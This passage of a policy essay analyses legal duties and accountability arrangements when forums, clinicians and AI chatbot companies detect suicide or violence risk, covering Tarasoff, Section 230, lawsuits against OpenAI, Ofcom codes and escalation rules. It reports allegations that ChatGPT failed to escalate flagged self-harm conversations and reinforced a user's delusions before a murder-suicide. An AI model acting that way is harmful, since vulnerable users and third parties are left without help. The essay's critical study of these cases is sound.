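| Infers a caller's emotions from their voice | Probably yes | A separate entry covers emotion recognition from biometric data, which doesn't include ordinary text |

A service can't always rely on how the vendor labels its product. If a forum connected an ordinary moderation tool to a system that sent ambulances, the new purpose could make the tool high-risk, and the forum would then take on the provider's duties. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only preparatory work, but not those that profile people, and scoring someone's suicide risk probably counts as profiling.

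The duties for uses on this list were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of regulated products, including some medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. Once the rules apply, people significantly affected by a decision based on a listed system can generally ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the decision.

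Most peer forums and chatbots will therefore probably fall outside these oversight rules, as will most services that operate only in Britain. Their users will depend instead on data protection, consumer and negligence law.

### The clinician

In most American states, people have no general duty to rescue a stranger or to control what someone else does. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) made an exception. A patient at a university hospital told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, and officers held him briefly and released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later.

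The California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The police already knew in that case, so contacting them doesn't automatically satisfy the duty.

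The duty is based on the relationship between therapist and patient. The therapist has taken on the patient's care, and a court can compare the therapist's judgment with the profession's standards. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

The duty to warn others doesn't necessarily apply to suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court held that a psychiatrist was not liable for failing to warn a patient's parents that she was suicidal, but could still be liable for treating her carelessly. A duty clinician on a forum may therefore have to assess Rowan competently without having to tell her family. It is less clear whether Rowan becomes the clinician's patient when the clinician reads her posts and sends her a message. This may depend on the state or country and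 on what the service promised.

People without clinical training have more protection. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had no duty to refer him to a mental health professional. The court was reluctant to impose liability on voluntary, non-commercial help. The ruling would help a volunteer moderator more than a company that employs qualified staff and advertises them.

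A 2025 Illinois law also bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or detect a client's emotions or mental state in therapy. A suicide-risk flag arguably detects mental state, so a telehealth company with a system like Cerebral's would need legal advice before using it in Illinois. Peer support falls outside the law's definition of therapy.

### Should the duty extend to platforms?

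Supporters of a Tarasoff duty for AI companies can point out that a company may be the only one that knows of a threat, and that OpenAI already refers some users to the police. California courts have also found special relationships outside clinics. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that universities have a duty to protect students from foreseeable violence during curricular activities.

The main difficulty is finding a standard for judging the company. A therapist has met the patient and has professional training and written guidance on assessing danger, while a reviewer works from a transcript, which may be fiction, and applies rules that the company wrote. A court could ask what a reasonable reviewer would have done, but reviewers don't belong to an established profession whose standards the court could use.

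A second problem is deciding whom to warn. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites Mother Jones's reporting that OpenAI banned the user's first account over discussion of an attack on a well-known shopping mall. The attack eight months later was at a school. Under a rule limited to identifiable victims, OpenAI might have had no specific person to warn. A duty to tell the police would avoid this problem, but would be broader than the duty California now imposes on therapists.

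A wider duty could also do harm. Edwards (2014) compared American states that introduced duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5 percent. This may be because patients hid violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is a reason for caution, but it doesn't predict the effects of a wider duty, because states that adopt such laws may differ in other ways and people may not treat chatbots as they treat therapists.

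A duty would be easier to defend if it applied only when trained staff had read the conversations and concluded that the user posed a serious danger to other people. But that limit would give the company a reason not to employ people who might reach that conclusion.

### When an offer to watch creates a duty

A service with no duty to rescue can take on a legal duty by starting to help. Under a widely followed rule of American negligence law, someone who undertakes to protect another person, even for free, must use reasonable care. They may be liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the danger, or if the harm happens because someone relied on their help.

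Rowan's forum tells members it doesn't provide crisis care, which makes it harder for members to claim they relied on constant monitoring. But a specific promise can create reliance despite a general disclaimer. If the clinician wrote that she would phone at one o'clock and forgot, Rowan might have waited for her instead of calling a helpline. Other members might have stopped trying to reach Rowan because a moderator had posted that staff were in touch.

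English law has a comparable rule. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable after it accepted an emergency call for a woman having an asthma attack and arrived late without good reason. Her doctor had been told that the ambulance was coming, and would otherwise have arranged another way to get her to hospital.

American websites have an extra defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users write. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman sued because Yahoo hadn't removed fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted. A federal appeal court rejected her claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed a task it had taken on, but allowed a claim based on an employee's alleged promise to remove the profiles. A forum may have similar protection for members'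 posts. It is less clear that the defence covers a chatbot's answers, because the company's own system produces them.

The fear that liability discourages monitoring has some historical basis. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable as a publisher of users' posts, partly because it moderated them. A service that ignored its users' posts would have faced less risk of liability. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, in part to remove this incentive not to moderate.

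The undertaking rule gives companies a milder version of the same incentive. A company that scans for suicidal messages creates more records that a family's lawyers can later use. But scanning for one purpose doesn't create a duty to prevent every suicide, and a company that deliberately avoids looking can still face claims that its product was defective or its advertising false. Laws such as SB 243 also reduce the advantage of not looking by requiring a protocol. The undertaking rule is more likely to make services careful about what they promise, which would be good for users if the promises became clearer and bad if the services offered less help.

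### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. A company can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this theory as a familiar doctrine in a new setting.

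The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50 percent confidence and 23 above 90 percent. It alleges that flags rose from two or three a week to more than 20, yet nothing ended the conversations, notified his parents or brought in a person. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm.

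If these figures are correct, they show that the software recognised the subject of the messages, but not that it could predict what Adam would do. It is also unclear what OpenAI knew if none of its employees had read the messages. A court could treat the scores as the company's own knowledge, or it could ask whether a reasonable company would have had someone read messages with scores like these. The second approach seems better because it focuses on the managers' decision about review and doesn't require the court to decide what software can know.

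OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The jury may have to decide whether repeated referrals were an adequate response if, as his family says, he kept returning to the subject.

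In the latest reported ruling, a procedural one in February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits, including Raine, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Not all of the lawsuits concern a death. Of the eight discussed in the motion to coordinate, five include wrongful death claims (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Four rely on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness. SB 243 could support such a claim in later cases, but it wasn't in force when Adam died.

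A newer suit focuses more directly on the failure to alert anyone. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, 23 days before he died in April 2026, and that OpenAI notified neither them nor the authorities. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) quotes his mother saying she was asleep in the same house. OpenAI offered parental alerts by then, but only for linked accounts. The court may therefore have to consider whether a company can leave it to parents to switch on a safeguard for children.

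Two early court rulings in related cases did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated one brought for his mother's estate, but the judge thought that encouraging harm to others and encouraging self-harm were not necessarily the same issue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May, at the request of the woman he had allegedly harassed, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

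### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in California in April 2026, and 30 people who were at the school followed in September. The plaintiffs allege negligence, strict product liability, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and negligent infliction of emotional distress, according to Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge survivors join 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI*. They also allege negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who lends a dangerous object, such as a car, to a person they should know is unfit to use it.

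The negligence claim depends heavily on OpenAI's failure to tell the police, so the plaintiffs have to show that the company had a duty to protect strangers from a user. The product claim concerns ChatGPT's design and its responses, and could succeed even if OpenAI had no duty to report anyone. For either claim, the plaintiffs must also connect OpenAI's conduct to an attack that happened eight months after the ban.

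OpenAI says the account didn't meet its threshold for a referral, but its first defence in court is that the cases belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company argues witnesses and records are there and that the attack raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment and firearms rules.

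The choice of court could greatly affect what the families receive. CityNews reports that, according to their lawyers, Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and relatives of a wrongfully killed child often recover nothing under British Columbia's law. Their American lawyer has said he expects to ask a jury for at least a billion dollars.

British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. It is asking the court to make OpenAI pay the province's recovery costs and change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's premier had earlier accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports.

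OpenAI wants the province's suit out of California too. The province replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). The province has the better argument on the question of who decided not to call the police, because people inside the company made that decision. But the effects of the attack, and what the police could have done with a report, are easier to investigate in Canada.

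In the latest reported ruling, a federal judge ordered that the ChatGPT logs filed in the victims' cases become public on 8 December 2026, with some redactions, according to Global News. The judge ruled that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, AI companies will find it harder to use that law to justify withholding a user's conversations from the police. The judge also said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. The ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a duty to report her.

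Lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University show what OpenAI may argue if the Tumbler Ridge cases go further. In one, the company claims that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept that, strict product liability will be unavailable and plaintiffs will have to prove carelessness. A victim's widow is also contesting OpenAI's use of the First Amendment as a defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

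### The suits by American states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation in the October suits as false claims of safety, especially to parents. The states' examples of harm include ChatGPT assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

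The October suits rest on consumer law (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). To prove deception, a state generally has to show that OpenAI misled consumers. It can therefore avoid some of the hardest questions in the families' cases, such as whether OpenAI had a duty to rescue a particular user and whether an alert would have saved a life. The drawback is that a company could reduce its exposure by making fewer claims about safety, without making its product any safer.

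OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the Florida State University shooting, which prompted Florida's investigation. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, the company calls ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use legitimately. This is a better defense against the claim that ChatGPT caused a crime than against the claim that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety.

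The latest reported ruling in the state cases decided only where Florida's would be heard. In September a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked the state court for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the order would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting its safety or developing new models without independent approval. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models. None of the requests WLRN lists would require OpenAI to have a person read flagged conversations or to alert anyone about a user in danger.

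## Arrangements that give the decision a named owner

A court decides who was responsible after someone has come to harm, often years later. A service can settle part of the question beforehand by naming the person who will answer for each decision. Togetherall, for example, has a named member of its Duty Team in charge at all hours. Three official schemes in Britain and Australia encourage or require something similar, but they mostly make someone accountable for a system rather than for a case like Rowan's.

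### Ofcom's accountable person

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act and publishes codes that describe how a forum or social platform can comply. Under its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a draft that includes amendments not yet in force, every provider should name one individual who is accountable to its most senior governance body for its duties on illegal content, reporting and complaints. That person must "explain and justify actions or decisions". At a charity, the governance body would normally be the trustees, who can replace someone whose explanation doesn't satisfy them, so the measure comes close to accountability in the sense used here.

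Ofcom's *Summary of our decisions* shows that the measure applies to services of every size and level of risk. Large services, and smaller ones at risk of several kinds of illegal content, should also write down what each senior manager involved is responsible for, set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation, and employ enough moderators to meet those targets.

A provider that follows the codes counts as complying with the Act. It can use another method if it records how that method meets the duty. Ofcom can fine a provider that breaches the duty up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

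None of this would have helped Rowan much. Her post wasn't illegal, so this measure wouldn't require the accountable person at her forum to explain why it sat unread. Ofcom (2025) describes its role as improving providers' systems rather than focusing on individual instances, and it has no power to resolve a user's complaint about online safety. Crisis services could also misread the title of a newer measure, "Crisis response". In Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026), the term refers to serious threats to public safety that involve a surge of content such as terrorism or hate.

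Many providers have struggled to name someone. In 2025 Ofcom collected 104 records of the risk assessments that the Act requires (*Online Safety Risk Assessments*, 2025). About two thirds of them, 69, didn't name the person responsible for the assessment, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. That person need not be the one accountable for compliance, but a provider that leaves out one name may well have left out the other. Ofcom told 11 providers to do more work on their assessments. In a bulletin (2025), it also told providers to confirm the name when they submitted their 2026 assessments. Ofcom then sent binding notices to more than 40 of the largest and riskiest sites and apps (*Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design*, 2026), which are unlikely to include a small charity's forum.

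### England's clinical safety standards

Two standards for health software in England, DCB0129 and DCB0160, come closer to covering the software that flags a patient. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the health or care organisation that uses the product. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A mental health trust that runs a peer forum with a flagging tool would probably have to follow DCB0160, and the tool's vendor would probably have to follow DCB0129. A company that runs a forum only for a university probably wouldn't have to follow either.

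Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm patients, their causes, the safeguards and the risk that remains. There must also be a safety case, a written argument that the product is safe enough to use. Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023) includes both documents in its appendices.

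One hazard of a flagging tool would be that it misses a patient who is about to attempt suicide. The causes might include indirect wording, or a language in which nobody has tested the tool. The safeguards might be a report button and regular checks of unflagged posts. The officer would then have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, so missed cases would have an owner before any occurred.

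The two standards also help when the developer understands the software's weaknesses but another organisation runs the service. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide a safety case and hazard log good enough for the buyer to make its own informed assessment. A supplier that passes this and the other checks receives a Clinical Authority to Release, while one that fails may lose the sale, which is probably a more immediate concern than legal action.

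Neither standard settles what to do about a particular patient on a given night. The safety officer is accountable for the tool's known weaknesses and probably isn't on shift. The details of both standards may also change, because NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* invited comments on them until 11 September 2026.

### Australia's digital mental health standards

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *National Safety and Quality Digital Mental Health Standards* (2025) cover services that offer counselling, treatment or peer support by phone, text, website or app. Action 3.10 covers recognising acute deterioration (a sudden worsening in someone's mental state), action 3.11 covers escalating care, and action 3.12 covers responding. In the Commission's guide for providers, *NSQDMH Standards* (2022), these follow action 3.09, on transfer of care. A service must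 show that it has systems for all of these actions.

These actions concern the care of individual users, so they apply more directly to a single case than Ofcom's measure or the English standards do. But an assessor checks whether the service has a working process, not whether it treated a particular person properly. A process that passes assessment can still fail, for example on a Saturday night when the only clinician is ill.

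The scheme relies on accreditation, which began in November 2022 and lasts three years. eMHPrac, an Australian programme that trains health practitioners in digital mental health, described participation as voluntary, but a funder can make it compulsory in practice by paying only accredited services. According to QIP's *National Safety and Quality Digital Mental Health (NSQDMH) Standards*, the standards apply to each digital service separately, so a charity with a forum and a text line can't use one service's accreditation to cover the other. The standards exclude decision support tools for clinicians, so the vendor of a flagging tool may have no duties under them. The English standards are stronger on vendors' duties.

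### Rules for holding a case

A service still needs rules that a moderator can follow in the middle of the night. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance recommends that a community's procedures state who decides in each situation and whom moderators should escalate to. *Decision trees for moderation*, from New Zealand's online safety organisation Netsafe, gives clear instructions for immediate danger, including calling the emergency number. But it advises a moderator who is still unsure about a post to leave a holding comment, write to the user privately and raise the matter in the moderators' chat. Each person who reads that chat may assume that another will deal with it.

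A service can give every case one named holder at a time. The holder doesn't have to do all the work, but has to make sure that somebody takes the next step. Flags that nobody has opened should also have a holder. The moderator on shift can hold all of them from the moment the software raises them, but can't be held accountable for the length of the queue.

Responsibility for a decision should transfer only when the person taking it over accepts it, whether the handover is between colleagues or to a clinic. A pilot taking over the controls from another, for example, says so aloud. When the case goes to the police or a clinic, the service should still name someone to check that help arrived.

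A case also needs a time limit, after which it is escalated. If a clinician hasn't accepted a referral within five minutes, the software can ring the next person on the rota. The last person has to accept, or the case could circulate all night. The limits add up to the longest time a flagged case should take to reach a clinician. With 15 minutes to open a flag, 15 to refer it and five for each of two clinicians, the total is 40 minutes, far below ReachOut's limit of 24 hours. If 50 flags are waiting, many limits will expire together and the backup will get a stream of calls. The calls are unpleasant, but they alert someone senior that the shift is understaffed while there is still time to help.

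The service needs a default for when people disagree. If two moderators can't agree whether to refer a case to the clinician, they should refer it, since an unnecessary referral takes only a few minutes of the clinician's time. Sending the police without consent is different because the visit can do harm. A service might ask a second clinician, then send police only if the person has named a time within the next few hours and nobody can reach them. Another service might never send police without consent. Either way, managers should choose the default in advance and be accountable for it.

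Finally, anyone who decides not to escalate a serious case should write down their reason and when they will review the case. Two sentences are enough. Without this note, the decision may leave no record, as in Rowan's case. Sending the police without consent should also require a written reason, so that nobody has an incentive to send them just to avoid paperwork.

### A disputed case at 2 a.m.

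In this invented case, Leila moderates a forum, Farah is the duty clinician, and Marcus, the backup clinician, is asleep with his phone on. The forum uses the time limits and the default for police visits described above. A member called Kit gave a mobile number when he registered.

| Time | What happens | Who holds the case |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | Kit posts that he has made up his mind and that it will be over by morning. The software flags the post. | Leila |
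| 2.03 | Leila hides the post, writes to Kit privately and asks whether he is thinking about suicide. | Leila |
| 2.09 | Kit replies that he is fine and that she should forget it. Two members report that he has just said goodbye to them. Leila refers the case to Farah. | Leila |
| 2.14 | Farah is on the phone to another member and hasn't accepted. The software rings Marcus. | Leila |
| 2.17 | Marcus accepts the case and starts reading Kit's earlier posts. | Marcus |
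| 2.25 | Marcus rings Kit, who doesn't pick up, and sends him a text. He thinks they should wait, because Kit answered Leila and gave no sign of having acted. Leila wants to call the police now because of the goodbyes. | Marcus |
| 2.27 | Neither persuades the other. Marcus records the disagreement and asks Farah for a second opinion. | Marcus |
| 2.35 | Farah has finished her call. She agrees with Marcus, but only until 2.50. Marcus writes down his reason and the new deadline. | Marcus |
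| 2.50 | Kit hasn't answered two more calls. The default now applies, and Marcus rings the police. | Marcus |
| 2.58 | The police control room confirms that it has taken the case. Marcus stays responsible for checking what happens. | Police |
| 4.10 | Marcus rings back. Officers have found Kit at home, unharmed and angry that they came. | Marcus, for follow-up |

Under these rules, Leila kept the case for eight minutes after 2.09 and knew it was hers. With a looser procedure, she might have referred it at 2.09 and moved on to the next flag, while Farah knew nothing about it until her own call ended.

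If Kit complains about the visit, Marcus can explain how he tried to reach Kit first, and the managers can defend the default that led to the call. Kit may still think they were wrong. If Kit had died at 2.45, the same record would have shown that two clinicians decided to wait and that Leila objected. A reviewer could then ask all three what they knew. The rules didn't make anyone better at predicting what Kit would do.

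They also relied on a second clinician being available and on a flag being raised. If the software had scored Kit's post too low, no deadline would have started until the two members reported him.

### One accountable role for each part

Several of the decisions that affected what happened that night were made well before 2 a.m., and the review comes afterwards. The table lists the one role responsible for each part, with a rough equivalent at a company that runs an AI chatbot.

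| Part of the decision | Forum or text line | AI company | Power the role needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Clinical safety officer or clinical lead | Head of safety | To change the setting or withdraw the tool |
| Individual decision | Current holder of the case | Reviewer who accepted the case | To overrule the software and take the time the case needs |
| Staffing | Service manager | Head of the review team | To add shifts, or stop taking new conversations |
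| Handover | Duty clinician | Reviewer who sent the alert or referral | To ring a contact who answers at any hour |
| Later review | Senior clinician who took no part in the case | Outside reviewer who reports to the board | To see every record and interview anyone involved |

The people responsible for the threshold and for staffing have to agree, since a lower threshold needs more moderators. The reviewer should report to the board or trustees, since the reviewer may have to criticise a budget that the chief executive approved. At a small charity one person may fill several of these roles, but nobody should review their own decision.

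### Checking the parts nobody sees

The person who owns the threshold can't judge it without knowing whom the software misses, so somebody has to read a sample of unflagged messages. The sample needs to be large. In the hypothetical service from the section on automated flags, the stricter threshold leaves 9,831 of 10,000 messages unflagged, and 30 of those come from people at risk. An auditor who reads 500 unflagged messages at random will find one or two of the 30 on average, and has about a one in five chance of finding none.

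A sample with no misses is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe. By a standard rule of thumb, finding no misses in 500 messages is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 percent, which here would mean about 59 missed people. Six monthly samples of the same size would contain about nine missed messages, which might be enough to show a pattern.

The auditor can find more misses by concentrating on messages that scored just below the threshold. She also needs to read some chosen at random, because messages from people who write indirectly may score close to zero. Since anyone she finds may still be in danger, she should read recent messages and be able to refer a case at once. Users should know that staff may read messages that the software hasn't flagged.

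Ofcom's draft codes offer a useful model for recording the threshold, although they apply it to software that detects images of child sexual abuse. Under the codes, the provider should write down how it balanced missed images against false alarms, and review the balance at least every six months. The human checks in that measure cover only images the software has detected, so they would reveal false alarms but not misses. A crisis service that copied the measure would also have to check the sample of unflagged messages.

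A service should also log every time a person goes against the software or a senior colleague overrules a junior one. Each entry should record both names, the time and the reason. If moderators dismiss nearly every flag of one kind, the software probably needs fixing. If one moderator dismisses twice as many flags as her colleagues, she may need training, or she may be the only one who reads them properly. In the Tumbler Ridge dispute, a log like this would show whether anyone overruled OpenAI's investigators, as the lawsuits allege.

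Staff are more likely to report mistakes if they don't expect punishment for them. Airlines and hospitals therefore try to review incidents without blame, by asking why a decision seemed reasonable at the time. A service can do this and still hold staff accountable. Accountability requires someone who can impose consequences, but these can include a different rota, a new threshold or more supervision, and the service can reserve discipline for people who were reckless or hid what they did. Reviewers should also look at ordinary cases, including ones where nobody called the police. If they read the record before they learn the outcome, they are less likely to treat every early sign as obvious. The person the case was about should have a chance to contribute.

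Outsiders need published counts to judge the whole system. The most useful would be the numbers of messages, flags, flags opened within the time limit, cases referred to a clinician, and police visits with and without consent, along with the results of the samples. A count of police referrals, like OpenAI's, is hard to interpret without the numbers for the earlier steps. Publication can distort behaviour, since a moderator who knows that the charity will publish how quickly flags are opened may rush to open them and read them badly. In its draft codes, Ofcom anticipates a similar problem by asking providers to balance speed against accuracy when they set targets. A small forum should publish yearly rather than monthly totals, because a monthly count of one could identify a member.

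### What a named owner can cost

A named person may escalate too often in order to protect herself. If the service considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, then by the earlier formula it should act when the risk is above about 2 percent. A clinician who fears that one death will end her career, and that nobody will ask about an unnecessary police visit, may behave as if a miss were 500 times as bad. Her threshold would then be 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2 percent, and the harm would fall on the people she sends the police to. A service can reduce this pressure by reviewing unwanted visits as seriously as missed cases and by protecting staff who followed the rules. It can't remove the pressure entirely, because a death attracts far more attention than a frightened person who never contacts the service again.

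The named person may also lack real authority. Ofcom's measure makes someone accountable to the board, but its wording doesn't include a budget for that person or the right to stop a product launch. A company could appoint a junior compliance officer and blame them when something goes wrong, which would put them in the crumple zone that Elish describes. The children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation welcomed the stronger governance rules but warned in *Holes not fixed* that they won't by themselves make services safe by design. The best protection is to list the person's powers next to their name. If the person responsible for staffing can't add a shift, whoever refused the funding should be named instead.

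Small charities may be unable to afford a clinician on duty at all times. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes almost five people working 35 hours each, before holidays and illness, and a backup like Marcus adds to the cost. Ofcom's measure is much cheaper because it requires only a named person and someone for that person to report to. Several respondents to Ofcom's consultation still called its governance proposals disproportionate for small services. Ofcom replied in *Governance and risks management* that it had left providers room to adapt the measures, and it still applied them to non-profit and community-moderated services. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners had told Ofcom that smaller platforms with less moderation can be more harmful than large ones.

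A volunteer forum has cheaper options than employing its own clinicians. It can share a duty clinician with other charities, ask its commissioner to pay for one, or limit its opening hours and tell members when nobody is monitoring the forum. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance advises communities to match their procedures to their time and resources. Some forums might still close if the requirements were too strict, and their members could then confide in a chatbot or in nobody. It therefore makes sense to require every service to name who decides on escalation, but to require round-the-clock clinical cover only from services that promise it or can afford it.

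### What nobody has shown yet

The case for these arrangements rests mostly on reasoning and on experience in other fields. Ofcom's *Best practice online harms report* drew its governance principles from fields such as financial services and motor sport. Ofcom publishes the number of assessments, investigations and fines, which shows whether companies follow the rules but not whether fewer people come to harm. The ReachOut trial tested triage software, not named ownership. There is also no evidence on how often a named clinician calls the police to protect herself, or on how many small forums would close under these arrangements.

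A trial of the new rules would be possible, but it would probably have to measure something other than deaths. If one forum member in 1,000 died by suicide each year and the rules prevented a fifth of those deaths, researchers would need about 350,000 members in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably in one year. A group of smaller forums could instead introduce the rules at different times and compare how long cases waited for a holder, how many people at risk the audits found, and how many police visits were unwanted. They could also ask users some weeks later whether the response had helped.
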